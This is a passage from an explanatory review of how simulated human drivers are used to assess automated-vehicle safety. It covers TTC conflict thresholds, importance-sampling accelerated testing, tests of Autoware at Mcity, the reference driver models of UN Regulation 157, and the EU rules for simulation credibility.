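Results from other studies depend heavily on the road layout. In *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), automating 90% of vehicles reduced conflicts by 48% at a junction with traffic lights, 98% at a roundabout and 100% at a priority junction. It is hard to believe that a real priority junction would have no conflicts when one driver in ten is human. In *Simulating and modelling the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles*, Papadoulis, Imprialou and colleagues later added sensor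 errors, so that at least the automated vehicles in the comparison could make mistakes.

### A threshold made for human drivers

The 1.5 s threshold reflects how quickly people react. An automated vehicle that reacts faster can keep a shorter gap with the same safety, but SSAM then counts a conflict at a smaller difference in speed. If a follower at speed $v$ keeps a headway $T$, its gap is $vT$, and the TTC falls below a threshold $\tau$ when the closing speed exceeds

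$$\Delta v = \frac{vT}{\tau}$$

The table applies this to a follower at 20 m/s, leaving out the standstill gap:

| Follower | Headway (s) | TTC threshold (s) | Closing speed that counts as a conflict (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, Vissim default | 0.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| Automated, as in Papadoulis and colleagues | 0.6 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Automated | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Automated | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
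| Automated | 0.5 | 0.75 | 13.3 |

An automated vehicle at 0.5 s gets into a "conflict" almost twice as easily as a human driver with the human threshold, but less easily with a threshold of 0.75 s.

Morando, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Safety Impact of Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measures*, show how much this choice can move a result. They gave automated vehicles a headway of 0.5 s and human drivers 0.9 s, and simulated a junction with traffic lights in Melbourne and a roundabout in New York State. They kept the 1.5 s threshold for any pair that included a human driver but tried two lower ones for pairs of automated vehicles. With only automated vehicles on the road, the number of conflicts fell by:

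| | Threshold 1 s | Threshold 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | about 20% | 52% |
| Roundabout | 29% | 62% |

At the Melbourne junction, raising the conflict threshold for automated vehicles from 0.75 to 1 s increased the number of conflicts from 412 to about 690, although the vehicles drove in exactly the same way. All-human traffic had 863 conflicts, so the lower threshold more than doubled the apparent benefit of automation. Applying the human threshold of 1.5 s to all vehicles would probably have eliminated that benefit.

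Papadoulis and colleagues found, by contrast, that thresholds from 1 to 3 s hardly changed their percentages. The two findings are compatible because Papadoulis and colleagues changed the threshold for all vehicles at once, so the counts before and after automation moved together. Morando and colleagues changed it only for automated pairs, so they compared traffic under a strict standard with traffic under a lenient one. Whether the lenient standard is justified depends on how fast automated vehicles react, which conflict counts do not measure.

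Time to collision (TTC) does not account for reaction time, so it can mark a safe short headway as dangerous and miss a dangerous one. Two vehicles travelling at 20 m/s with a headway of 0.5 s are 10 m apart. If the leader makes an emergency stop and the follower brakes equally hard after 0.1 s, the follower uses up 2 m of the gap. With the 1.33 s delay that Li and colleagues measured in a car with adaptive cruise control, the follower would need 27 m and would crash. While both vehicles hold their speed, TTC is infinite in both cases, and the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) reports no conflict.

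### Putting human error back

Simulated drivers crash for realistic reasons only if the model includes those reasons. The Human Driver Model and the Delft framework, for example, add perception errors and workload. *Colliding Particles* (Hamdar and Mahmassani, 2009) compares several acceleration models by how well they handle accidents as well as congestion.

Yan and colleagues base driver errors on data instead. In about 8,200 hours of recorded motorway driving, they counted how often drivers chose each action in each situation, such as a given speed, gap and closing speed. The 33 possible actions are 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side. Every 0.1 s, each simulated driver draws one action at random according to these frequencies. The result is called a *naturalistic driving environment*. Small errors in the frequencies build up over a long simulation, so Yan and colleagues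 adjusted the probabilities until the long-run spread of speeds and gaps matched the recordings. The simulated drivers then changed lanes every 4.86 km on average, compared with 4.45 km on real roads.

A simulation that matches ordinary driving may not produce realistic crashes. The simulated cars completed every lane change in one second without adjusting their speed, and could brake at no more than 4 m/s². Both simplifications make encounters harsher than on a real road, so the 276 crashes may be too many. Independent draws at each step have the opposite effect of making crashes too rare, because they seldom produce a long lapse. If a driver had a 50% chance of not braking at each step, the chance of not braking for two seconds would be about one in a million, but a real driver reading a message may easily go that long without braking.

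In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add lapses explicitly. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. A driver who ignores the car ahead may run into it, and one who ignores a car in the next lane may cut in dangerously.

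They then adjust these probabilities to match crash records. If $A_{k,i}$ is the rate of crash type $k$ that error $i$ causes in the simulation, and $I_i$ the factor by which they change the probability of that error, the new rate should be

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

Suppose the simulation produces two rear-end crashes per million miles, all from ignoring the car ahead, and the records show one. A factor of 0.5 would correct this. In practice each error contributes to several types of crash, so an optimisation finds the factors that bring all the crash rates as close as possible to the records. Crashes are only roughly proportional to errors, so Liu and colleagues limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation and repeat the process.

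The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulated traffic, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because the simulation is calibrated to crash statistics. The mix of crash types also resembles Ann Arbor's, but several kinds of lapse could produce it. Many short lapses and a few long ones can lead to the same crash rate among human drivers, yet they test an automated vehicle differently. A driver who looks up after one second may still brake, but if the driver looks up after four, the automated vehicle has to avoid the crash alone.

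### Accelerated testing

Realistic crash rates make simulation slow. At three crashes per million miles, it takes about 33 million miles to observe 100 crashes, and the estimated rate would still typically be off by 10%. *Accelerated testing* makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for having done so, a technique that statisticians call importance sampling. The formula is

$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

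Here $x_i$ is everything the background traffic does in run $i$, $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that behaviour on a real road, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the accelerated simulation. The value $c_i$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. A crash the simulation made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose that another driver cuts in without looking on one trip in 100,000, and that the vehicle under test crashes in 20% of these cases and never otherwise. The true rate is then two crashes per million trips. An engineer who simulates 10,000 trips and makes the cut-in happen on one trip in ten can expect 1,000 cut-ins and 200 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the true probability of a cut-in divided by the simulated one, which is (1/100,000)/(1/10) = 1/10,000. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives the true rate of two per million.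 At the real frequency of cut-ins, it would take about 100 million trips to see 200 crashes.

But the engineer has to know the real frequency of the cut-in. Suppose it actually happens on one trip in 50,000:

| | Assumed frequency is right | Cut-in is really twice as common |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 10,000 accelerated trips | 200 | 200 |
| Weight of each crash | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated crashes per million trips | 2 | 2 |
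| True crashes per million trips | 2 | 4 |

The estimate is wrong by the same factor of two as the assumed frequency, and nothing in the test reveals the error. More trips only narrow the statistical uncertainty around the wrong number. If human drivers crashed three times per million trips, the vehicle would appear safer than human drivers even though it is more dangerous. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents the simulator that Liu and colleagues use, states more generally that a crash rate is accurate only if the traffic represents real driving.

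In a real test, the weight is a product of ratios from many time steps, one for each action that the simulation made more or less likely. If four successive probabilities are each off by 20% in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of about two.

Liu and colleagues calculate a *criticality* for each nearby vehicle to decide which actions to favour. For each manoeuvre the vehicle could make, they multiply how often a real driver would make it by how likely it is to cause a crash, and add up the results. The simulation then makes the vehicle with the highest criticality behave more dangerously, while the others drive as usual.

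The software under test is a black box, so the likelihood of a crash comes from a model of a human driver. If the software fails in a situation that a person would handle easily, the simulation does not sample that situation more often, and a crash there counts at nearly full weight. In the example above, a single crash among the 9,000 trips without a cut-in would raise the estimate from two to more than 100 per million. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the estimate from a single test can then be far too high or too low.

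### Testing an open-source driving system

Liu and colleagues applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. They gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so the test covers its decisions but not its perception.

The *Behavioral Competency Test*, one half of the assessment, resembles a driving examination with 14 tasks. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded possible test cases by how hard the vehicle under test would have to brake. In a high-risk case, it has to brake harder than 99% of the recorded drivers did. They left out trivial cases and those in which a collision was unavoidable, and ran each remaining case three times. A single collision meant failure. Autoware passed six tasks, and the table shows some of the results:

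| Task | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 71% | fail |
| Another vehicle turns left across the path | 56% | fail |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 46% | fail |
| Left turn through oncoming traffic | 3% | fail |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0% | pass |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0% | pass |

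A pass doesn't imply human-like driving, because Autoware overreacted in 81% of the cut-in runs. As in log replay, the other car in the cut-in test does not respond to the vehicle under test. It moves over at constant speed, which makes the test easy to repeat on a real track but means the other driver does nothing to help.

The *Driving Intelligence Test*, the other half, uses the accelerated traffic. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with traffic lights and roundabouts, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. A twofold error in the assumed frequency of driver lapses would change this to 500 or 2,000 times, still far above the human rate. For a system close to the human rate, the same error would determine whether it appeared safer than human drivers. The comparison also favours human drivers somewhat, because the simulation counts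 impacts below 5 mph, many of which would probably never enter official crash records.

The laps exposed faults that nobody had designed a test for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an encroaching car and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to let a car facing a red light pass, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. Some collisions are more ambiguous, such as those in roundabouts where Autoware had priority and did not slow down for cars that forced their way in. How much such crashes add to the estimated rate depends directly on how often the simulated drivers fail to yield.

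Liu and colleagues also ran the tests on the real Mcity track. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten of its test cases, which covered two tasks and used a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. A Lincoln with Autoware drove among virtual cars and crashed in several ways, as it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues think the two main remaining gaps are in the realism of human behaviour over long periods and of simulated sensor data.

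### Drivers who cannot see everything

Some crashes happen to attentive drivers because a building or parked van hides the other vehicle. Most simulations give each driver the position of every nearby vehicle, so simulated drivers brake for cars that a real driver could not see. In *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) correct this with a neural network that calculates each driver's field of view. Any vehicle hidden behind another gets a weight of zero in the network's input. The simulated driver therefore responds late, when the hidden car comes into view, as a person would.

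The network also contains several sub-networks, which learn different driving styles from recordings. In the same left turn, one style may be tight and slow and another wide and fast. A further stage learns by trial and error to correct the path, and is rewarded when the resulting encounters resemble recorded ones. Hu and colleagues judge the resemblance by five quantities: the time to collision and the relative speed when a driver starts to adjust speed, the same two when the adjustment ends, and the duration of the adjustment.

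They compared their drivers with SMART, the model that predicts movements as tokens, at a junction in the United States. The table shows how far the simulated distribution of each quantity is from the recorded one, where 0 means identical:

| Quantity | SMART | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial TTC | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| Initial relative speed | 0.053 | 0.031 |
| Duration of the adjustment | 0.423 | 0.254 |
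| Final TTC | 0.057 | 0.025 |
| Final relative speed | 0.214 | 0.028 |

The average distance from the recorded paths was almost the same, at 0.57 m for Hu and colleagues' model and 0.59 m for SMART. Two models can follow the recorded paths about equally closely and still differ greatly in how their drivers resolve a conflict. The comparison somewhat favors Hu and colleagues' model, because they gave SMART only placeholder map data and trained their own model on the same five quantities they used to evaluate it.

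The gain is smaller in encounters where drivers could not see everything. There, the distance for the final TTC fell only from 0.154 with SMART to 0.144, so how close the generated drivers come to a collision is hardly more realistic than before. Modelling the field of view mainly made their hesitation more realistic, reducing the distance for the time they took to adjust from 0.646 to 0.317.

The training also discourages the rare, dangerous encounters that matter most in a safety test, because the reward is highest for the most common values of each quantity and falls when a generated driver comes close to another vehicle. Hu and colleagues measured the style of the encounters, not the crash rate, and have not yet put an automated vehicle among these drivers.

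## The simulated human driver used as a pass mark

The simulated drivers described so far make up the traffic around the vehicle under test. Regulators also put a simulated driver in place of that vehicle, in the same dangerous situation. If the simulated driver crashes, they do not require the automated system to avoid the crash. This *reference driver model* sets the pass mark, so a small change in how it reacts can turn an excusable crash into a failed test.

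The best-known example is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car within its motorway lane and may ask the driver to take back control. The regulation entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

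### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which publishes the regulation, describes three critical situations in Annex 3: cut-ins, sharp braking by the vehicle ahead, and *cut-outs*, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one.

An engineer simulates each situation many times with different speeds, gaps and sideways movements. A case is *preventable* if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver avoids the crash, and *unpreventable* otherwise. An automated system has to avoid the preventable crashes. UNECE expects some systems to also avoid crashes that a person could not.

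Annex 3 offers two driver models as guidance. One reacts when fixed thresholds are crossed, and the other uses fuzzy logic to judge how dangerous a situation is, instead of only whether it is dangerous. Both can only brake, so a crash that a driver could have avoided only by steering counts as unpreventable.

### A driver with fixed thresholds

The threshold model came from Japan. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, report that its developers took the parameters from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

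1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane without any response. Beyond that, the driver starts to perceive a cut-in.
2. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
3. If the time to collision (TTC) is then below 2 s, the driver brakes. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

Suppose the other car is 10 m/s slower and keeps its speed. The gap shrinks by 10 m every second until the brakes act:

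| Stage | Duration (s) | Gap used (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 | 5.5 |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.02 | 3.9 |
| Total | 2.77 | 21.0 |

If the gap is less than about 21 m when the other car strays 0.375 m from its lane centre, the simulated driver hits it, and the crash counts as unpreventable. Without the 0.4 s allowed for judging the risk, the limit would be about 17 m.

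An automated system that crashes whenever the gap is below 20 m would crash nine times in 20 cut-ins of this kind with gaps of 11, 12, 13 m and so on up to 30 m. With the 0.4 s, all nine crashes count as unpreventable and the system passes. Without it, the crashes at 17, 18 and 19 m count as preventable and the system fails, although it drove the same way.

The limit moves by the closing speed times 0.4 s, which is 8 m at 20 m/s. Braking strength matters much less. UNECE allows 0.85 g once the other car is fully in the lane, but even if the driver braked that hard from the start, the limit at 10 m/s would fall by only 0.6 m.

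At closing speeds above about 26 m/s (93 km/h), the 2 s threshold leaves the simulated driver too little time to slow down enough at 7.6 m/s², so it crashes however early the other car moves over. This could happen if a system travelling at 130 km/h met a car pulling out at 35 km/h. UNECE's example data sheets for cut-ins only go up to 60 km/h, so they don't include closing speeds this high.

The same driver handles the other two situations with different triggers. In a cut-out, the 0.4 s begins when the car ahead moves 0.375 m from its lane centre. At 60 km/h, the driver needs about 42 m to stop. A 2 s headway provides 33 m and the departing car's length adds about 5 m, so the driver can avoid a crash if the obstacle is at least 4 m beyond that car. UNECE states that the driver avoids every such obstacle at this headway, which is plausible because the departing car also needs room to steer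 around it. When the car ahead brakes, the 0.4 s begins once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

### A driver who brakes in proportion to the risk

The Fuzzy Safety Model, developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first checks whether the paths of the two vehicles will cross. The check is positive if the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the lane, and if

$$\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{u_{\text{lat}}} < \frac{d_{\text{lon}} + l_1 + l_2}{\Delta v} + 0.1$$

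The left side is the time the other car needs to cover the sideways distance $d_{\text{lat}}$ at its sideways speed $u_{\text{lat}}$. The right side is a margin of 0.1 s plus the time the driver needs to pass the other car completely, given the gap $d_{\text{lon}}$, the lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ of the two vehicles and the closing speed $\Delta v$.

The model then calculates two degrees of danger between 0 and 1. The *proactive* measure, PFS, rises when the gap would be too short if the other car suddenly braked at 7 m/s², which resembles the safe-speed condition in the Gipps model. The *critical* measure, CFS, rises when the gap is too short even if the other car keeps its speed. Together they determine how hard the driver brakes, in m/s²:

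$$b = \begin{cases} 4\cdot\text{PFS} & \text{if CFS} = 0\\ 4 + 2\cdot\text{CFS} & \text{if CFS} > 0 \end{cases}$$

The braking starts after 0.75 s. For a driver at 30 m/s and another car at 20 m/s, the values are:

| Gap (m) | PFS | CFS | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.52 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |

This driver never brakes as hard as the threshold model but can start braking much earlier, because small sideways movements are enough to trigger it. If both cars are 5 m long and their sides are 1.7 m apart, a sideways drift of 0.17 m/s at a gap of 90 m makes the path check positive. The driver then brakes at about 2 m/s² for a car that may only be wandering within its lane.

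The model skips the path check in a cut-out or behind a braking car because the obstacle is already in the lane. In a cut-out, it also waits until the departing car has moved 0.375 m from its lane centre.

### Three limits for the same cut-in

The main text of Regulation 157 also contains a binding requirement for cut-ins, which involves no simulated driver. The system must avoid the collision if the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, and

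$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

when its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. At 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m.

To compare this with the driver models, suppose the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s from the centre of a 3.5 m lane, and both cars are 1.8 m wide. The table gives the smallest gap at which a collision counts against the system, measured in each case when the other car has strayed 0.375 m:

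| Standard | Gap (m) |
|---|---|
| Threshold model | 21.0 |
| Binding formula | 19.6 |
| Threshold model without the 0.4 s | 17.0 |
| Fuzzy model | 14.4 |

A smaller gap means a stricter standard. The fuzzy model is the strictest here because it responds as soon as the car starts to drift, 0.375 s before the reaction time in the threshold model begins. A collision at a gap of 16 m would therefore be preventable under the fuzzy model but not under the threshold model. The binding formula also depends on sideways speed, and it becomes more lenient than the threshold model if the other car moves over at less than about 0.85 m/s.

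### Thirty-eight near-crashes

A model that represents a competent and careful driver should at least avoid crashes that ordinary drivers avoided. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested whether models do so with cut-ins from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own cars for up to three years.

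Olleja and colleagues started with 685 events. They and an earlier student project removed the unsuitable ones, which left 38 near-crashes. They reconstructed the other car's path by drawing boxes around it in the front-camera video. To remove the human response, they kept the camera car's speed constant from the moment it first decelerated at 0.2 m/s², and let each model take over the braking. The other car repeated its recorded path, as in log replay, which matters little here because that car was ahead.

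Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. With the models, the results were:

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Braked earlier than the human | n/a | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | n/a | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | n/a | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | n/a | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked before the other car reached the lane marking | 63% | 35% | 71% |
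| Median position of the other car when braking began | 0.23 m before the marking | 0.24 m past it | 0.30 m before it |

The threshold model's three crashes all occurred when the other car moved sideways quickly, because the model always brakes 1.15 s after noticing a cut-in. In that time, a car that drifts at 0.5 m/s moves 0.6 m, but one that swerves at 2 m/s moves 2.3 m and is mostly in the lane. The model doesn't reproduce people's tendency to react faster when a situation is more urgent.

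In three of the four events without braking, the other car sped up during the cut-in and the time to collision stayed above 2 s. None of the four ended in a crash, so they are not necessarily failures.

The fuzzy model has the opposite problem. It braked more than 2 s before the human driver in five events, and in one of them the other car was still two lanes away. Braking this early can make a safety standard based on the model unfair. Suppose a car drifts slightly, stays in its lane for two seconds and then swerves across. The fuzzy model brakes at the drift and avoids the crash. An attentive person would have ignored the drift and might not be able to avoid the swerve, yet the crash would count as preventable.

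### How much the near-crashes prove

If the threshold model crashes in three of the 24 events that required a response, its true crash rate in such events could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 32%.

The near-crashes are also events that people handled successfully, but this selection explains very little of the threshold model's 8% crash rate. A perfect model of the drivers would crash in these events about as often as real drivers crash in similar situations, and only three of the original 685 events (0.4%) were crashes. This comparison is rough because the original events include milder ones.

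The timing comparison is less certain because lifting a foot off the accelerator can cause a deceleration of 0.2 m/s², whereas the models respond only by braking. Some of the threshold model's half-second delay may therefore come from counting the moment a person eased off the accelerator as the start of their braking. If so, the fuzzy model braked even earlier relative to the human drivers than the figures suggest. This timing problem cannot explain the three crashes.

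The selection of drivers could shift the results in either direction. In the sample, 66% were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. But Olleja and colleagues also left out distracted drivers and events in which the driver steered away. Excluding distraction suits a model of a careful driver, and excluding steering suits models that can only brake. Without steering events, however, the study cannot show how often a person would have steered around the other car and avoided a crash that the models could not prevent.

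Near-crashes also cannot show whether the fuzzy model is too strict, because people avoided all of them. That test requires real crashes involving attentive drivers. If the fuzzy model avoids many of those, it sets a higher standard than a competent and careful person can meet. Olleja and colleagues recommend using both near-crashes and crashes.

### The case for the fuzzy model

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre argued for including the Fuzzy Safety Model in UN Regulation No. 157. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared it with the two models then in the regulation and an industry proposal called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Those three models assume that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully.

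Mattas and colleagues argue that this leaves out defensive driving. A careful driver who sees a slower car edging over slows down early and avoids the emergency. In their simulations, such anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases. They also found that the fuzzy model was the best of the four at classifying cases in real traffic data, and they present including it as a way to set higher safety standards for the first automated vehicles.

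The argument about anticipation is convincing, because a standard that ignores it excuses systems that drive into avoidable emergencies. The evidence from traffic data is weaker. According to Olleja and colleagues, the data were drone recordings of everyday driving on German motorways. If nobody crashed in the recordings, every cut-in was preventable. The only mistake a model can then make is to crash, so a model that brakes at every small drift will do well. In the same data, the fuzzy model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking.

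The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the pass mark. The fuzzy model's unnecessary braking is an error if the pass mark is meant to describe what people can do. If it is meant to describe what a regulator wants machines to do, a stricter standard may be reasonable, but then the words "competent and careful human driver" are misleading. A strict standard also has a drawback, because a system that copies the fuzzy driver would slow down for cars that are only wandering, which would annoy its users and surprise the drivers behind.

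### A driver who responds to surprise

Olleja and colleagues suggest giving the models a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed or the time until it enters the lane. They also recommend considering NIEON, a reference model that researchers at Waymo presented in 2024. The name stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and the model represents a road user who is sober, awake and looking in the right direction.

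In NIEON, a driver has expectations about what others will do and responds when events contradict them, rather than at a fixed threshold. In an invented example, a driver thinks there is a 2% chance that the car in the next lane is about to cut in. A slight drift is twice as common among cars about to cut in as among other cars, so it raises the probability only to 4%, and the driver does nothing. A fast sideways movement is 200 times as common among cars about to cut in, so it raises the probability from 2% to 80%, and the driver brakes at once.

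Such a driver would respond sooner to a swerve than the threshold model and would ignore many of the drifts that make the fuzzy model brake. But its response would depend on the assumed expectations, which researchers have to estimate from data. The timing could be wrong if they used near-crashes from one country to represent drivers in another.

The always attentive NIEON driver is also a higher standard than the average person, who is sometimes tired or distracted. A system that matched the average human crash rate could still fail against NIEON in individual situations. Recordings of human driving cannot settle which standard to use, because that is a choice about how safe automated vehicles should be.

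### What the European Union asks of simulation tools

Regulation 157 covers cars with a driver on board. For fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies. Its rule for cut-ins has the same structure as the binding formula in Regulation 157:

$$\text{TTC} \ge \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

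The maximum deceleration $\beta$ is 6 m/s², the reaction time $\rho$ is 0.1 s, and the time $\tau$ to reach full braking is 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.08 s, slightly stricter than the 1.18 s in Regulation 157. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, $\beta$ is 2.4 m/s² and $\tau$ is 0.12 s, so the limit rises to 2.24 s. If a car cuts in 20 m ahead at this closing speed, a driverless bus with such passengers may hit it without breaking this rule, but a driverless car with belted passengers must avoid the collision.

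Under the overall standard, the vehicle must not increase risk compared with a manually driven one in similar service, and the Commission suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers must also take into account how competently and carefully driven vehicles perform, but the Commission does not prescribe a driver model for this.

Manufacturers may use simulation to support their case, especially for situations that are hard to create on a test track. It cannot replace the required physical tests, and approval may not rest on simulation alone. The Commission also requires evidence that the simulation is credible:

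- **Records:** the manufacturer must keep each version of the software that produced approval data and be able to trace every result back to its set-up. Random simulations must be repeatable.
- **Sensitivity:** it must find the parameters that affect the results most and calibrate them carefully.
- **Validation:** it must compare the simulation with physical tests, using measures such as positions, speeds, TTC or the moment when braking starts.
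- **Uncertainty:** it must estimate how errors in the data, the parameters and the structure of the model affect the results, and add a safety margin where necessary.

The Commission sets no numerical limit on how far a simulation may differ from reality. The manufacturer chooses and justifies the tolerance, and the approval authority examines the documents and may run its own physical tests. The rules include the behaviour of other road users only as one example of what a manufacturer might validate, and contain no specific test of whether simulated drivers yield, follow or cut in as people do.

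An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the rules on simulation unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, so that manufacturers can sell cars with this function in unlimited numbers. At up to 30 km/h, these cars must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path, so this requirement does not distinguish between preventable and unpreventable crashes. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

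The requirement on uncertainty could do the most to expose weak driver models. The Commission suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. For background traffic, this could mean running the same test with IDM agents and with learned ones. Tests by Hagedorn and colleagues showed that replacing IDM agents with learned ones can sharply lower a planner's score in dense traffic. A manufacturer that found such a drop would have to justify relying on the higher score or allow for the difference in its safety margin.
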